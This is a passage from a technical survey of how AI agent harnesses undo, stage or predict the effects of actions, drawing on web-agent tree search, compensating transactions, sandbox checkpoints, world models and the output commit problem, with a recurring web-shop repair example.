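- **A GET request can change something.** On some sites, a "log out" link sends a GET request that ends the session. *WebOperator* itself lists logging out as destructive, but the first test clears the click because it is on a link, and the second clears the request because it is a GET. The program may then keep a tree of pages that the agent can no longer open. An early web standard, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods*, describes the harmlessness of GET as a convention, which nobody can guarantee that every site follows.
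- **A POST request can change nothing.** A GET request has to fit its search filters into the address, which limits their length and can expose them in server logs. Developers can avoid this by using POST, as InfoQ (2026) explains. If the payment dashboard has an "Apply filters" button that works this way, one click would make WebOperator discard its whole tree even though nothing on the server has changed.

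A newer standard, *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026), could reduce the second kind of error. It defines a request that can carry detailed search terms like a POST but is supposed to be as harmless as a GET. This would help only on sites that adopt it, and an agent would still have to trust those sites to use it correctly.

Mistaking a harmless request for a destructive one wastes earlier exploration, while missing a destructive request can lead the agent to repeat it or trust an outdated page. Rehearsal catches some of these misses, for example when a login form appears where the settings page should be, but it can't catch a change that isn't visible on the page.

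### How much the safer return helps

WebOperator solved 54.6% of WebArena tasks with GPT-4o and a budget of 20 steps, compared with 35.8% for Branch-and-Browse with the same model. It solved 24.4% with five steps and 42.7% with ten. About 40% of its successful attempts backtracked at least once, and fewer than 3% did so five or more times. Some of the attempts that backtracked might have succeeded without it.

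Removing and adding components gives a better idea of what helped. On a subset of 155 tasks, the basic agent, which proposed one action at a time and didn't search, solved 74. With better checks on its actions and several varied proposals at each step, it solved 85. Adding a simple tree search reduced the total to 80. Adding checkpoints and the special treatment of destructive actions left it at 80. The rule for choosing the next action raised it to 91, and rehearsing returns in a new tab raised it to 93.

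Most of the final gain over simple tree search therefore came from choosing actions well, and rehearsal accounted for only two more completed tasks. The basic agent was also much stronger than the one Koh and colleagues tested, so comparisons between complete systems exaggerate the effect of search. WebOperator could also retrieve examples of successful steps that another project had collected on WebArena's sites. An agent visiting an unfamiliar website wouldn't have such examples.

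These figures may understate the value of safer returns, because WebArena checks whether the agent achieved its goal and may miss some unwanted changes along the way. On real websites, WebOperator solved 63.6% of 129 WebVoyager tasks, compared with 48.8% for AgentOccam. But on sites that change constantly, the rehearsed page may never match the recorded one. WebOperator would then reject every attempt to return, and the agent could only continue from its current page.

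## The case for reversing or holding back outside effects

WebOperator handles changes on other people's servers mainly by postponing them. But many agent tasks consist of such changes, like correcting customer records, booking travel or issuing refunds. Guo and colleagues therefore argue that restoring the agent's own machine isn't enough, because its state has to match that of the outside services.

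A mismatch between the container and outside services can mislead the agent. Suppose it deletes 40 duplicate records from a hosted customer database and lists them in a local report, and the system then rolls back only the container. The rollback erases the report but leaves the records deleted. When the agent resumes, it will search for duplicates, find none and report that the data was clean from the start.

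Since most outside services offer no snapshots, the agent's system has to either reverse a change with a compensating action or hold it back until the agent has chosen a branch.

### An offsetting step for every step

Compensation comes from research on databases. A transaction that stays open for minutes blocks other users, so in 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting long jobs into "sagas". A saga is a series of short transactions, each of which commits immediately. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, describe how it works: every step T has a compensating step C, and if a step fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse. If the fourth step of a saga fails, the full sequence is:

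T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

The fourth step needs no compensation because each step takes either full effect or none. Undoing steps in reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, if an agent creates a customer account and then adds an order to it, the database may refuse to delete the account until the order is gone. The order matters less when steps are independent, and Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* notes that a system can sometimes undo them in parallel.

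The drawback is that other people can see and use the result of each step before the saga has finished. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) explains that to undo a step, traditional recovery would also have to cancel every transaction that had read the withdrawn data, then every transaction that had read theirs, and so on. Compensation leaves those transactions alone, but it guarantees only a state that satisfies the application's rules. That state may differ from the one that would have existed if the step had never happened.

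Their example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. By then, the sale may have triggered an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list. The shop's policy determines whether the customer gets a refund or store credit, and whether the shop cancels its order to the supplier. A system can't make these decisions just by reversing the original changes to the data.

Compensation is easiest when the operations commute, meaning that they give the same result in any order. Suppose a shop has ten kettles. The agent's test order reduces the stock to nine, and a customer's purchase reduces it to eight. If the agent compensates by adding one to the count, the stock is nine, as it would have been without the test. If it writes back the original ten, the database lists a kettle that the shop no longer has. Microsoft warns developers that restoring old data can overwrite changes others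 have made since.

### What a refund leaves behind

Suppose the agent charges a customer $50 while testing the checkout and then refunds the charge. The customer gets the money back, but the shop loses the processing fee, which Stripe doesn't return (*Understanding fees for refunded payments*). If that fee was $1.75, a search that makes and refunds a real charge on each of 20 branches costs the shop $35.

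The customer may also have tried to make another payment before the refund. With $50 less in the account, that payment may have failed and led to a penalty, which the refund doesn't cover.

The refund itself can fail. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, refunds come out of the shop's available balance. If the balance is too low, Stripe holds card refunds until there is enough money, and refunds to other payment methods fail. According to Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments*, Stripe marks a bank transfer refund as succeeded when it expects the money to arrive, but the customer's bank may send the money back. The refund then needs further action, and it counts as failed if that action is still outstanding 45 days after the refund was created, which is longer than a search can wait to learn whether its rollback worked.

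Reversing a credit can be harder than reversing a debit. Enterprise Integration Patterns' *Compensating Action* describes a bank that credits an account by mistake and finds that the owner has already withdrawn the money. The bank may let the account go negative or try to collect the debt, but it sometimes has to write off the loss.

Korth and colleagues require a compensation to finish once it has begun, since abandoning it halfway makes no sense. Microsoft advises developers to record how far the compensation has got, make each undo step safe to repeat, and alert a person if it keeps failing. The system must also know what to undo. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) point out in *UndoBench* that a charge can go through while its confirmation is lost, which leaves the agent unsure whether there is anything to refund.

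### One checkpoint for both sides

Planarian, which Guo and colleagues presented in September 2026, combines local checkpoints with compensation for remote changes. Its agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for tools. Planarian puts a proxy, a program that relays requests, between the agent and each service. When the agent sends a database command that changes data, the proxy runs three commands in a single transaction:

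1. It copies the rows that the agent's command is about to change.
2. It runs the agent's command.
3. It records the keys that identify the affected rows.

The proxy then adds a compensating action to a log. This action restores changed or deleted rows from the saved copies and deletes new rows by their keys. The database needs no snapshot feature, so the method could work with many services that, unlike Neon and Dolt, can't create branches.

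Planarian offers three operations on top of this:

- **Snapshot.** Planarian waits for running commands and remote calls to finish and blocks new ones. It saves the container's files and processes and notes the current position in the log.
- **Rollback.** It stops the container, runs every compensating action recorded since that position, newest first, and then restores the files and processes.
- **Fork.** It starts a second container from the saved local state.

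The local part is fast because Planarian avoids the full checkpoint that CRIU, the Linux tool that saves processes, normally makes after a restore. CRIU can limit a checkpoint to memory that has changed since the last one, but after a restore the kernel marks all memory as changed. The resulting full checkpoints slow down a tree search, which restores states often. Planarian clears the marks before the restored processes resume, and adjusts a timestamp so that CRIU accepts the earlier checkpoint as a starting point. With 8 GB of memory in use, this made the first save after a rollback 11 times as fast.

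Guo and colleagues' most striking result comes from computer games, where the model could return to an earlier snapshot instead of starting over whenever a round ended, for instance because Mario had died. Within 100 steps, it scored 15 times as high in Mario as an agent without snapshots, and 1.4 times as high in both Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. Some of this gain didn't come from rolling back, since a version that took snapshots but never rolled back also beat the agent without them, possibly because taking snapshots changes the timing of the game. The games also have no remote state, so these results don't test compensation.

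Guo and colleagues replayed recorded tree searches on nine system-administration tasks. Planarian took snapshots 10 times as fast as a system that saved everything each time, but the whole search took only 9% longer with that system. Each step included two model calls, and most of the saving of snapshots happened while the agent waited for them.

Without a search, Planarian added 1% to the completion time of command-line tasks and up to 3% on software build tasks. It added 3% on 50 database tasks, the only test that used the proxy. Each database request took 1.3 times as long, but this accounted for less than 0.3% of the total time. Because this test also replayed recorded requests, it shows that compensation adds little time but doesn't show whether compensation helps an agent complete more tasks.

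The design has four main limits:

- Planarian refuses any remote request that it can't compensate, so it would block the web shop's email to the customer altogether.
- The prototype handles only SQL databases. It saves rows, and saved rows don't record the width of a column, so the shop's column repair would need its own undo rule.
- If a service can't branch, a forked container can't use the proxy, because changes from different branches would mix in the same database. The agent can then try remote changes one after another but not in parallel.
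- It assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is working on.

That last assumption would often be false in a live shop. Suppose the agent changes an order's delivery method as a test, and the customer then pays, which changes the order's status from "unpaid" to "paid". Rolling back the test restores the whole saved row, including the "unpaid" status, so the shop may not send the goods. A rule that reversed only the delivery method would avoid this, but someone would have to write it.

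### Who writes the undo step, and when

SagaLLM, Chang and Geng's system, prepares every undo step in advance. In their main example, a model plans a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne, and the user approves the plan. Before booking anything, the system turns the plan into a list of five bookings and pairs each with a cancellation. If the hotel in Cologne turns out to be full, a plain saga would cancel the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, possibly with a fee for each. SagaLLM also records which bookings depend on one another, so it can replan only the affected part of the trip. In a similar case, Microsoft's guide recommends offering the customer another hotel and letting them decide whether to cancel the flights.

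This approach suits jobs whose steps are known before they start. A searching agent chooses its steps as it goes, so it can't list them all beforehand. Chang and Geng tested their system on planning problems, such as rescheduling a family dinner after a delayed flight, not on real cancellations.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) records undo steps while its agents repair faults in cloud systems run by Kubernetes, software that manages groups of containers. Kubernetes adjusts the running system to match a description of how each component should be set up. Whenever an agent changes a component, STRATUS saves the component's earlier description. To undo a failed repair, a separate program goes through these records from newest to oldest and has Kubernetes return each component to its earlier setup.

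STRATUS allows an action only if it has an undo step. It rejects some destructive commands and replaces others, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The agent may run up to 20 commands as one repair attempt. The system then compares the severity of the fault before and after:

severity = w₁ · alerts + w₂ · broken service guarantees + w₃ · unhealthy machines

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. STRATUS keeps a repair if severity is no higher than before, and otherwise undoes the attempt. In one example from Chen, Pan and colleagues, severity rises from 12 to 18 while the agent moves work off a machine, then falls to 9, so the repair stays. They prove that severity is never higher after an attempt than before it, assuming that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. The proof doesn't cover what happens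 during an attempt, when customers may notice the rise to 18.

| System | What the undo step consists of | When the system creates it |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A cancellation for each booking | Before the first booking |
| STRATUS | The component's earlier setup | When the agent changes the component |
| Planarian | Saved rows and the keys of new ones | When the agent changes the data |

Creating undo steps during the work suits a search better, but it gives people less opportunity to check them. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) object in *POLAR* that people can inspect STRATUS's record of undo steps only after the agent has acted. With SagaLLM, a person could see a booking's cancellation terms before approving it.

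The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that researchers often describe rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well agents recover with them. STRATUS is an exception. With GPT-4o, it solved 9 of 13 repair problems. When Chen, Pan and colleagues allowed only one attempt, it solved 2. When they let it retry without first undoing the failed attempt, it solved 3 and took about 1,220 seconds per problem instead of 810. Retrying alone therefore helped little, probably because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next.

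This is the most direct evidence that reversing actions improves an agent's results, although 13 problems are few and the cloud systems were emulated. The setting was also favorable, because Kubernetes keeps a precise description of each component and the operator controls the whole system. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an application's own data and its interactions with outside services are harder to undo. In the web shop, STRATUS's method could restore an earlier version of the server's setup but not the orders customers had placed since.

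### Holding effects back until commit

Staging delays an effect, which avoids the need to undo it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates changes it can discard from effects it can't take back. When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a private copy, visible to the agent in later steps but to nobody else. When the agent sends a message or calls an outside service to change something, Cordon holds the request in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks the whole sequence of actions. If the check succeeds, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

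Staging works well for the email in the web shop. Each of the three repair branches could end by adding an email to its own outbox. Committing the column branch would send its email and delete the other two, so the customer would never hear about the abandoned repairs. Best-of-N could use staging the same way.

Chen, Dong and colleagues designed Cordon mainly for security. In one of their examples, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarizes the log and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each step looks harmless, but together they might leak the key. Cordon checks the message before releasing it, so it may be able to trace the message back to the log.

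Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An agent without protection completed the harmful action in all 45, versions of existing defenses stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. This is strong evidence that a delay gives a system time to catch mistakes. It is weaker evidence of how often Cordon would succeed elsewhere, because the researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for. Only two of the five kinds involved information leaving the machine, and the other three involved harmful changes to files.

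Cordon didn't seem to hurt the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. With Cordon, the agent solved 90.0% of a sample from τ-bench, a suite of customer-service tasks, compared with 87.5% without it. On a sample from Terminal-Bench, the agent solved every task either way. Chen, Dong and colleagues didn't test a search that compares several branches.

Cordon can stage only what passes through it. If a plug-in contacts a service in a way that Cordon can't observe, Cordon either blocks it or records that the effect is beyond its control. Its private copies cover files but not running processes, so a search that depends on a live server would need a whole-machine checkpoint as well. Once Cordon has released a message, the message's effects can only be compensated for.

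### When the next step needs the reply

Staging fails when the agent can't continue without the service's response. For example, to test a repair to the web shop's checkout, the agent places an order, and the shop asks the payment company to create a payment. The company replies with a reference number, and the length of that number broke the checkout. If the system holds back the payment request, no number arrives and the agent can't tell whether the repair works. Holding back the email doesn't cause this problem, because it is the last step and nothing depends on a reply.

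The same problem affects reading. If an agent stages a change to a shared calendar and then looks up the next free hour, the calendar service may return the hour the agent just filled, because it hasn't received the change. Cordon's private copy solves this for files, but a system would need its own working model of the calendar to do the same for the calendar.

A staged request can also go out of date while it waits. By the time an agent commits its travel plan, someone else may have taken the hotel room. Booking the room during the search would have secured it, but the agent might then have had to pay a cancellation fee if it chose another plan.

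Some services allow free cancellation before an action becomes final. Stripe lets a shop cancel a payment before it completes, so the agent could create a payment, read the reference number and cancel. The request still reaches Stripe, but the shop avoids the fee it would still owe after a refund. Some hotels also allow free cancellation until a certain date, although a room that an agent holds for comparison is unavailable to other guests in the meantime.

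Where no such option exists, the system can combine the two methods, compensating for requests whose replies the agent needs and staging the rest. Enterprise Integration Patterns recommends performing the action that is hardest to reverse last, and Microsoft recommends placing irreversible steps after all critical checks. That works for the shop's email, but not for an irreversible request whose reply the agent needs early. The harness could invent a reply to let the agent continue, but any test the repair then passes would rely on a guess about the payment company's reference numbers.

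## The case for predicting outcomes instead of trying them

Predicting a service's reply may help an agent decide what to do next, though it can't prove that a repair works. World models are designed to make such predictions. While an agent compares predicted results, it sends no emails and makes no payments. It also needs no snapshot or rollback, because only its own context has changed.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, argue for predicting the outcomes of actions on websites instead of trying them. On Amazon alone, an agent can submit an order, create an account or change privacy settings, and backtracking may not undo any of these. Koh and colleagues' tree search resets the site, but an ordinary visitor can't do that. A language model was trained on so many web pages that it can often predict where a link leads, even on a site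 it has never visited.

### How an agent plans with predictions

WebDreamer, Gu and colleagues' system, repeats five steps:

1. The agent's model proposes several actions for the current page and drops those that are unlikely to help.
2. A world model, which can be the same language model, looks at the screenshot and describes what each action would change.
3. To look further ahead, the model imagines a next action on the described page and describes its result, up to a set number of steps called the horizon.
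4. A judge scores each imagined future from 0 to 1, in the same way as in Koh and colleagues' search.
5. The agent performs only the first action of the best future, looks at the real page and starts again.

In one example, the agent can click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a search box. The predicted future that starts with "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8, so the agent clicks that link. Each round starts from a real page, so a wrong prediction doesn't carry over into the next round, although the effects of the action it led to do.

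Some world models instead predict the next screen as an image. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents one for Microsoft Office. It first describes the change in words and then generates the next screenshot, so an agent can compare the predicted results of several actions.

### What WebDreamer gained

Gu and colleagues compared three GPT-4o agents on 233 VisualWebArena tasks. The times and action counts below are averages for the shopping tasks.

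| Method | Success rate, all tasks | Actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 17.6% | 4.5 | 88 |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 4.5 | 179 |
| Tree search on the real site | 26.2% | 11.4 | 786 |

Tree search solved about six more tasks than WebDreamer but took more than four times as long. Some of that time went to resetting the site and replaying actions, so restoring the site faster would narrow the time gap.

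The better argument for WebDreamer comes from live websites, where Gu and colleagues couldn't run the tree search. WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, and from 20.2% to 25.0%, or about five tasks, on the 104 tasks of Mind2Web-Live.

Predicting the results of actions seems to have helped the agent beyond any benefit from comparing several actions, at least with GPT-4o as the judge. When Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and had the judge score the actions directly, the agent did only slightly better than one that took one action at a time.

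Dreamer-7B is a smaller world model trained on 3.1 million examples of web interactions. To collect them, a program clicked, hovered and typed more or less at random on pages across the web, and a larger model described what changed each time. The training raised the small model's result on VisualWebArena from 17.2% to 21.9%. This approach still requires real exploration on other people's websites, but only once, during training.

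### Giving the world model a manual

A general model may not know how a particular program works. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of inserting a picture at the cursor's position in a document. Without a tutorial, the agent lost the position and got stuck. With one, it used the "Insert Image" command, which left the cursor where it was.

R-WoM searches manuals and how-to articles for passages that match the task, and gives them to both the world model and the judge. The world model writes a whole future in one reply, whereas WebDreamer calls a model again for each step. The judge then ranks the futures against each other, because scoring them separately often fails to distinguish between plausible ones.

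Mei and colleagues tested R-WoM on fewer than 90 OSWorld tasks, which they chose because tutorials existed for them. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tokens are the small units of text and images that a model processes.

| Method | Success rate | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 59.1% | 29 million |
| Tutorials without lookahead | 60.4% | 31 million |
| WebDreamer | 62.1% | 205 million |
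| R-WoM | 67.8% | 69 million |
| R-WoM, predicting only when needed | 66.4% | 32 million |

In the last version, the agent's model proposes a single action when the next step is clear, and the program skips the prediction if several proposals are equivalent. These changes cut world model use by 84% and kept most of the gain, so few steps seem to need a prediction.

The gain over taking one action at a time was about 9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 10 with the much weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Mei and colleagues didn't test a judge that had the tutorials but no predictions, so the tutorials and the judge may account for much of the gain. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that even true previews added little once an agent had a tutorial.

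### How accurate the predictions are

Models' measured accuracy depends heavily on what they are asked to do. Mei and colleagues showed three models a web page, an action and two possible next pages. One was the correct page and the other was a similar-looking page from the same session. The models picked the correct page 77–86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the models had to write a plan for a whole task, only 50–65% of the plans agreed with the software's instructions. With retrieved tutorials, 85–95% of the plans agreed, although this test had only 40 examples.

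Describing the next page is harder than recognizing it. In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), a model describes the page an action would lead to. A judge that sees neither the action nor the current page then uses the description to choose between the true next page and one produced by a different action. GPT-4o's descriptions led to the right choice 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. The figure was 74.5% for WebDreamer's small model and 80.8% for a new model trained with a reward whenever its description led the judge to the right page.

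A model trained on the same data to predict the full structure of the next page scored only 47.8%. Most of a page stays the same whichever button the agent presses, so a prediction can be mostly correct and still leave out the difference that matters.

The new model also helped an agent finish tasks. On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, GPT-4o solved 13.9% of tasks when it took one action at a time. It solved 21.8% when it ranked five proposed actions without predictions, and 28.5% when it also had the predicted results. Comparing options accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement, and prediction accounted for the rest.

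Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction*, found less support for prediction on phone tasks. They trained one judge to rank actions using recorded correct actions, and a second that was also given a predicted screen for each option. Training raised the ranking score by 0.17–0.18 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while adding predicted screens changed it by less than 0.001. The judge without predictions also did better on complete tasks than an agent that used a world model.

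Prediction may mostly make up for a weak judge, which would help reconcile these results. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* reports a test in which a simple trained judge picked the best of five actions 55.8% of the time without predictions and 72.7% with them. WebArbiter, a judge trained to reason about the actions, reached 74.6% without predictions. None of these tests measures how often a prediction stops an agent from doing something harmful, although preventing harm is a large part of the case for world models.

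### What the screen doesn't show

Suppose two phones show the same empty text box but have different text on their clipboards. A world model that receives only the screen and the action "paste" must make the same prediction for both. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) tests world models on 800 such pairs from Android apps, in which the hidden difference is in saved items, the clipboard, list order or a timer. Two world models each predicted both outcomes correctly in 0% of the pairs.

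The result follows from how the test works, but the repairs show that the models could mostly predict correctly once they had the missing fact. Giving them the full history of screens and actions solved about half of the clipboard pairs and few of the others. Telling them the hidden state solved 84–100%. Adding a small model to work out the hidden state from the history brought the result to about 80%. That method works only if the history contains the missing fact. In the web shop, the checkout page shows neither the column's width nor the length of the new reference numbers, so a world model could easily predict that the order will go through.

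Company software can hide even more of an action's effects. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment built on ServiceNow, a platform for running company IT, with more than 4,000 business rules. In one example, an agent assigns two assets, such as laptops, to an employee. An automatic rule then lowers the employee's security clearance because they hold more than three assets, which triggers another rule that takes away assets requiring the higher clearance. The agent sees only two messages confirming that the assignments succeeded.

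Leading models consistently failed to predict such chains. When Gupta and colleagues showed agents a log of the actual database changes, success rose as much as sevenfold. An agent searching a real environment can also miss the effects of an action it has performed if it doesn't know where to look.

### Convincing pages that don't exist

Mistakes compound in imagined futures too, because the model bases each new prediction on its earlier ones. After a real action, the agent can correct itself by looking at the actual page, but it can't do this after an imagined action.

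Gu and colleagues found that WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. On longer horizons, the model simulated clicks on elements that weren't on the predicted page. Every simulated future then seemed to lead towards the goal, and the judge could no longer tell them apart. R-WoM's tutorials delayed the problem, and its results peaked at a horizon of about three steps.

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how well actions chosen inside a trained world model work in the real environment. Their model predicted the next page of WebShop, a simulated online shop, exactly right 79% of the time. Seven agents succeeded in an average of 30% of tasks when they worked in the shop, and 20% when they worked inside the world model and the researchers replayed their actions in the shop. The drop was much smaller in simpler text games with fixed rules. A shop's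 search results are harder to predict because they depend on its stock.

Predicted screens can also look fine but fail to support the steps of a task. *GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) started world models from a real phone screen and fed each predicted screen back in as the next starting point. It then measured what share of the steps in a recorded session could be carried out on the predicted screens before one became impossible. The best model, GPT Image 2, supported an average of 16.7% of the steps, although its screens scored 99.9 out of 100 for usability.

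Fu and colleagues examined 200 failures. About 42% came from missing knowledge of how an app behaves, 33% from small errors that grew, and 25% from lost context, such as a saved item that disappeared. Results were better when an agent could choose its own actions on the imagined screens. It reached 70.9% of the milestones in the world GPT-5.5 generated, but GPT-5.5 was also the agent and the judge, which may have inflated the score.

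### The reply from real search

Those who search real environments can point out that prediction is weakest where an agent most needs to look ahead. In the web shop, for example, a world model can't predict that the library upgrade will break the basket page, because that depends on code it hasn't been given. *WebSynthesis* (2025) argues more generally that prediction methods are unreliable for planning during a task because they depend heavily on how realistic the world model is.

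Trying a short command may take less time than predicting its outcome if the operator controls the machine, and it shows the actual result. Prediction requires at least one more model call, which often takes seconds, while DeltaBox can restore a coding environment in milliseconds. This advantage doesn't extend to actions the agent can't undo, such as sending an email or changing something on a live website.

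### Predict first, then try what can be undone

The two approaches can work together. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a world model as a cheaper go-between for the agent and the real environment, not a replacement for reality. Researchers have built several versions of this idea:

- **Checking one action.** The agent proposes an action as usual and performs it only if the world model predicts success. Li, Wang and colleagues recommend this for high-stakes actions that the agent can't reverse.
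- **Asking for better options.** In *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026), a judge rates its confidence in each predicted result. If it has little confidence in any of them, the agent's model receives the reasons and proposes new actions.
- **Choosing what to test.** *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a system for software repair that writes imaginary test reports for several patches. It then runs the real, expensive tests only on the patch with the best report.
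- **Letting the agent decide.** In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), the agent chooses at each step whether to simulate an action or perform it. Both kinds of result go into the same history, so a wrong prediction can influence later choices as if it had really happened.

Choosing what to test comes closest to fully combining prediction with trial, because a patch is easy to undo. A search could extend this approach by predicting the result of every candidate, discarding the clearly bad ones, and trying the remaining reversible ones in a fork. For the web shop, the agent might use the world model to rule out reinstalling the whole site, since that could erase customers' uploads. It would then test only the three original repairs.

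Screening by prediction has to be lenient. If a judge picks the better of two options 80% of the time, discarding the option it rejects loses the better one in 20% of cases, and later tests can't recover it. It is safer to use predictions to decide which reversible option to try first than to eliminate all but one.

The email is different because the agent can't try sending it at all. A world model might still predict that the email would reach the customer before the repair goes live, and the agent can then hold it until after the commit.

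## Which effects no rollback can take back

The web shop's operator can hold back the agent's email until the repair is live, but the harness still needs a rule for when to release it. Designers of distributed systems, in which computers work together by exchanging messages, faced the same problem decades ago. After a crash, their systems returned to a saved state, but someone outside might already have received output that the restored system had no record of.

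### The output commit problem

Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002) that a printer can't unprint a character and a cash machine can't recover money it has handed to a customer. They model everything outside the system as a single process that can't roll back or take part in recovery. Before sending output to that process, the system must make sure it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. They call this the output commit problem and credit it to a 1985 paper by Strom and Yemini.

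The patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* describes Strom and Yemini's solution, which is to track what each output depends on. Every machine numbers the messages it processes and saves them to permanent storage, so that it can repeat its work after a crash. Each message it sends lists the latest message it depends on at each machine. Suppose a receipt depends on message 12 at machine A, message 5 at B and message 8 at C. If A has saved its messages up to 14, B up to 5 and C up to 7, the receipt has to wait until C saves message 8.

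Even an acknowledgement counts as output, and withholding it can cause delays and timeouts. The patent therefore suggests sending an early acknowledgement that the message has arrived and a later one that the sender no longer needs to keep a copy. In the web shop, the agent could similarly send "We have received your complaint" at once, because it is true on every branch, but would have to wait before sending "the checkout works again".

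Output has to wait much longer in a tree search than in crash recovery. After a crash, a system tries to keep as much work as it can, so output only has to wait for storage. A search discards most of its work on purpose. In a full tree with three actions per state and a depth of four, it keeps the four states on the chosen path and discards the other 116 below the root. Saving a state doesn't make its output safe to release, because the search may abandon the state even if it can restore it perfectly. The harness has to hold the output until it knows that the search will keep the branch, which usually means until the commit. It can release output earlier only if every remaining branch passes through the state that produced it and the system gives up the ability to return to any state before that one.

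Speculative execution can also cause effects that can't be rolled back. It saves time by running an agent's likely next steps early, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. *AOSpec* (2026) uses sandboxes such as DeltaBox to reverse changes to files and processes, and doesn't run a step early if it can't isolate the effects. *B-PASTE* (2026) marks points in each branch after which outside effects need confirmation.

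*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) allows an early step if it only reads data or generates text, if the correct run would overwrite its effect, or if the system can stage the effect. It forbids all other early steps, however good the odds, because the expected cost of a wrong guess in its formula is only

(1 − P) · C

where P is the chance that the guess is right and C is the cost of the early run. With P = 0.9 and a run that costs 2 cents, the expected waste is 0.2 cents. But if the step emails a customer, one run in ten sends an email based on a wrong guess, and the formula gives that no cost.

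In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue that an agent's ability to change course depends on which of its actions it can undo, and that a better planner can't remove this limit. They define ρ as the share of an agent's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. They infer that a run of n steps contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ) · n actions that are hard or impossible to undo. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. An agent with three harmless tools and one for email has ρ = 0.75, which would imply at least three such actions in 12 steps, but if it sends a single email at the end, there is only one. How often and how late the agent uses a risky tool therefore matters more than the share of its tools that are risky.

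The scheme also assumes that reading changes nothing, and it leaves elapsed time out of the agent's state. During a search, reads and elapsed time can both have lasting effects.

### Messages that someone has read

Sending a message gives the recipient a copy that the sender can't withdraw. Elnozahy and colleagues call a system's state inconsistent if the receiver's state shows that a message arrived but the sender's state doesn't show that it was sent. If the sender rolls back to a point before the message, the receiver has to roll back too, and so does any machine the receiver has sent messages to since. In the worst case, this "domino effect" takes the whole system back to its starting point.

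A rollback can't reset people. Suppose the agent on the library branch emails the customer that the checkout works again, then finds that the basket page is broken. The system restores the container, which erases the email from the shop's list of sent emails. The customer tries to order, fails and complains about an email that the shop has no record of sending. A correction doesn't remove the first email, but it helps if the customer reads it before trying to order.

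*Always-On Agents* argues that an agent's external commitments must remain traceable to the internal state that authorized them. A search therefore has to keep its record of sent messages where a rollback can't erase it.

### Calls that leave a trace

A discarded branch can also incur fees or use up a quota on an outside service. For example, a refund returns a customer's money but not the processing fee. Many services cap the number of calls an account can make in a given period. If a search makes three calls to the payment company from each of 40 states, its 120 calls would exceed a cap of 100 an hour. Restoring the container wouldn't restore the allowance. If the shop's checkout uses the same account, real customers might then be unable to pay.

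Read requests can also have effects that a rollback can't undo. According to the HTTP standard, quoted in thoughtbot's *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident*, most servers log every request, and the log could fill up and crash the server. Following an advertisement often charges an advertising account. Servers may also keep usage statistics, according to MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*. The standard still classes these requests as safe because the visitor didn't ask for the effects and isn't accountable for them. A single log entry rarely matters, but a search may repeat the same read on dozens of branches.

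Even looking something up can reserve it. In January 2008, Network Solutions, a company that sells domain names, began reserving available names for four days if a visitor looked them up but didn't buy them. The company said it wanted to stop others from registering them first. *Report on Domain Name Front Running* (2008), by the security committee (SSAC) of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, describes the practice. Under this policy, an agent that looked up 12 names on 12 branches and bought one would have left the other 11 reserved.

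### Time that passes during the search

Rollback restores a machine's files and memory, but time keeps passing outside the machine. Zhai and colleagues treat elapsed time as already lost, which is reasonable when deciding how far to roll back, since no choice can recover it. But someone has to decide before the search starts whether there is enough time for it.

A missed deadline is the simplest example of an effect that rollback can't undo. Xu and colleagues measured 353 seconds per save and restore on Amazon's virtual machines. At that rate, six returns to a checkpoint take about 35 minutes, so a hotel's 30-minute hold on a room would expire during the search.

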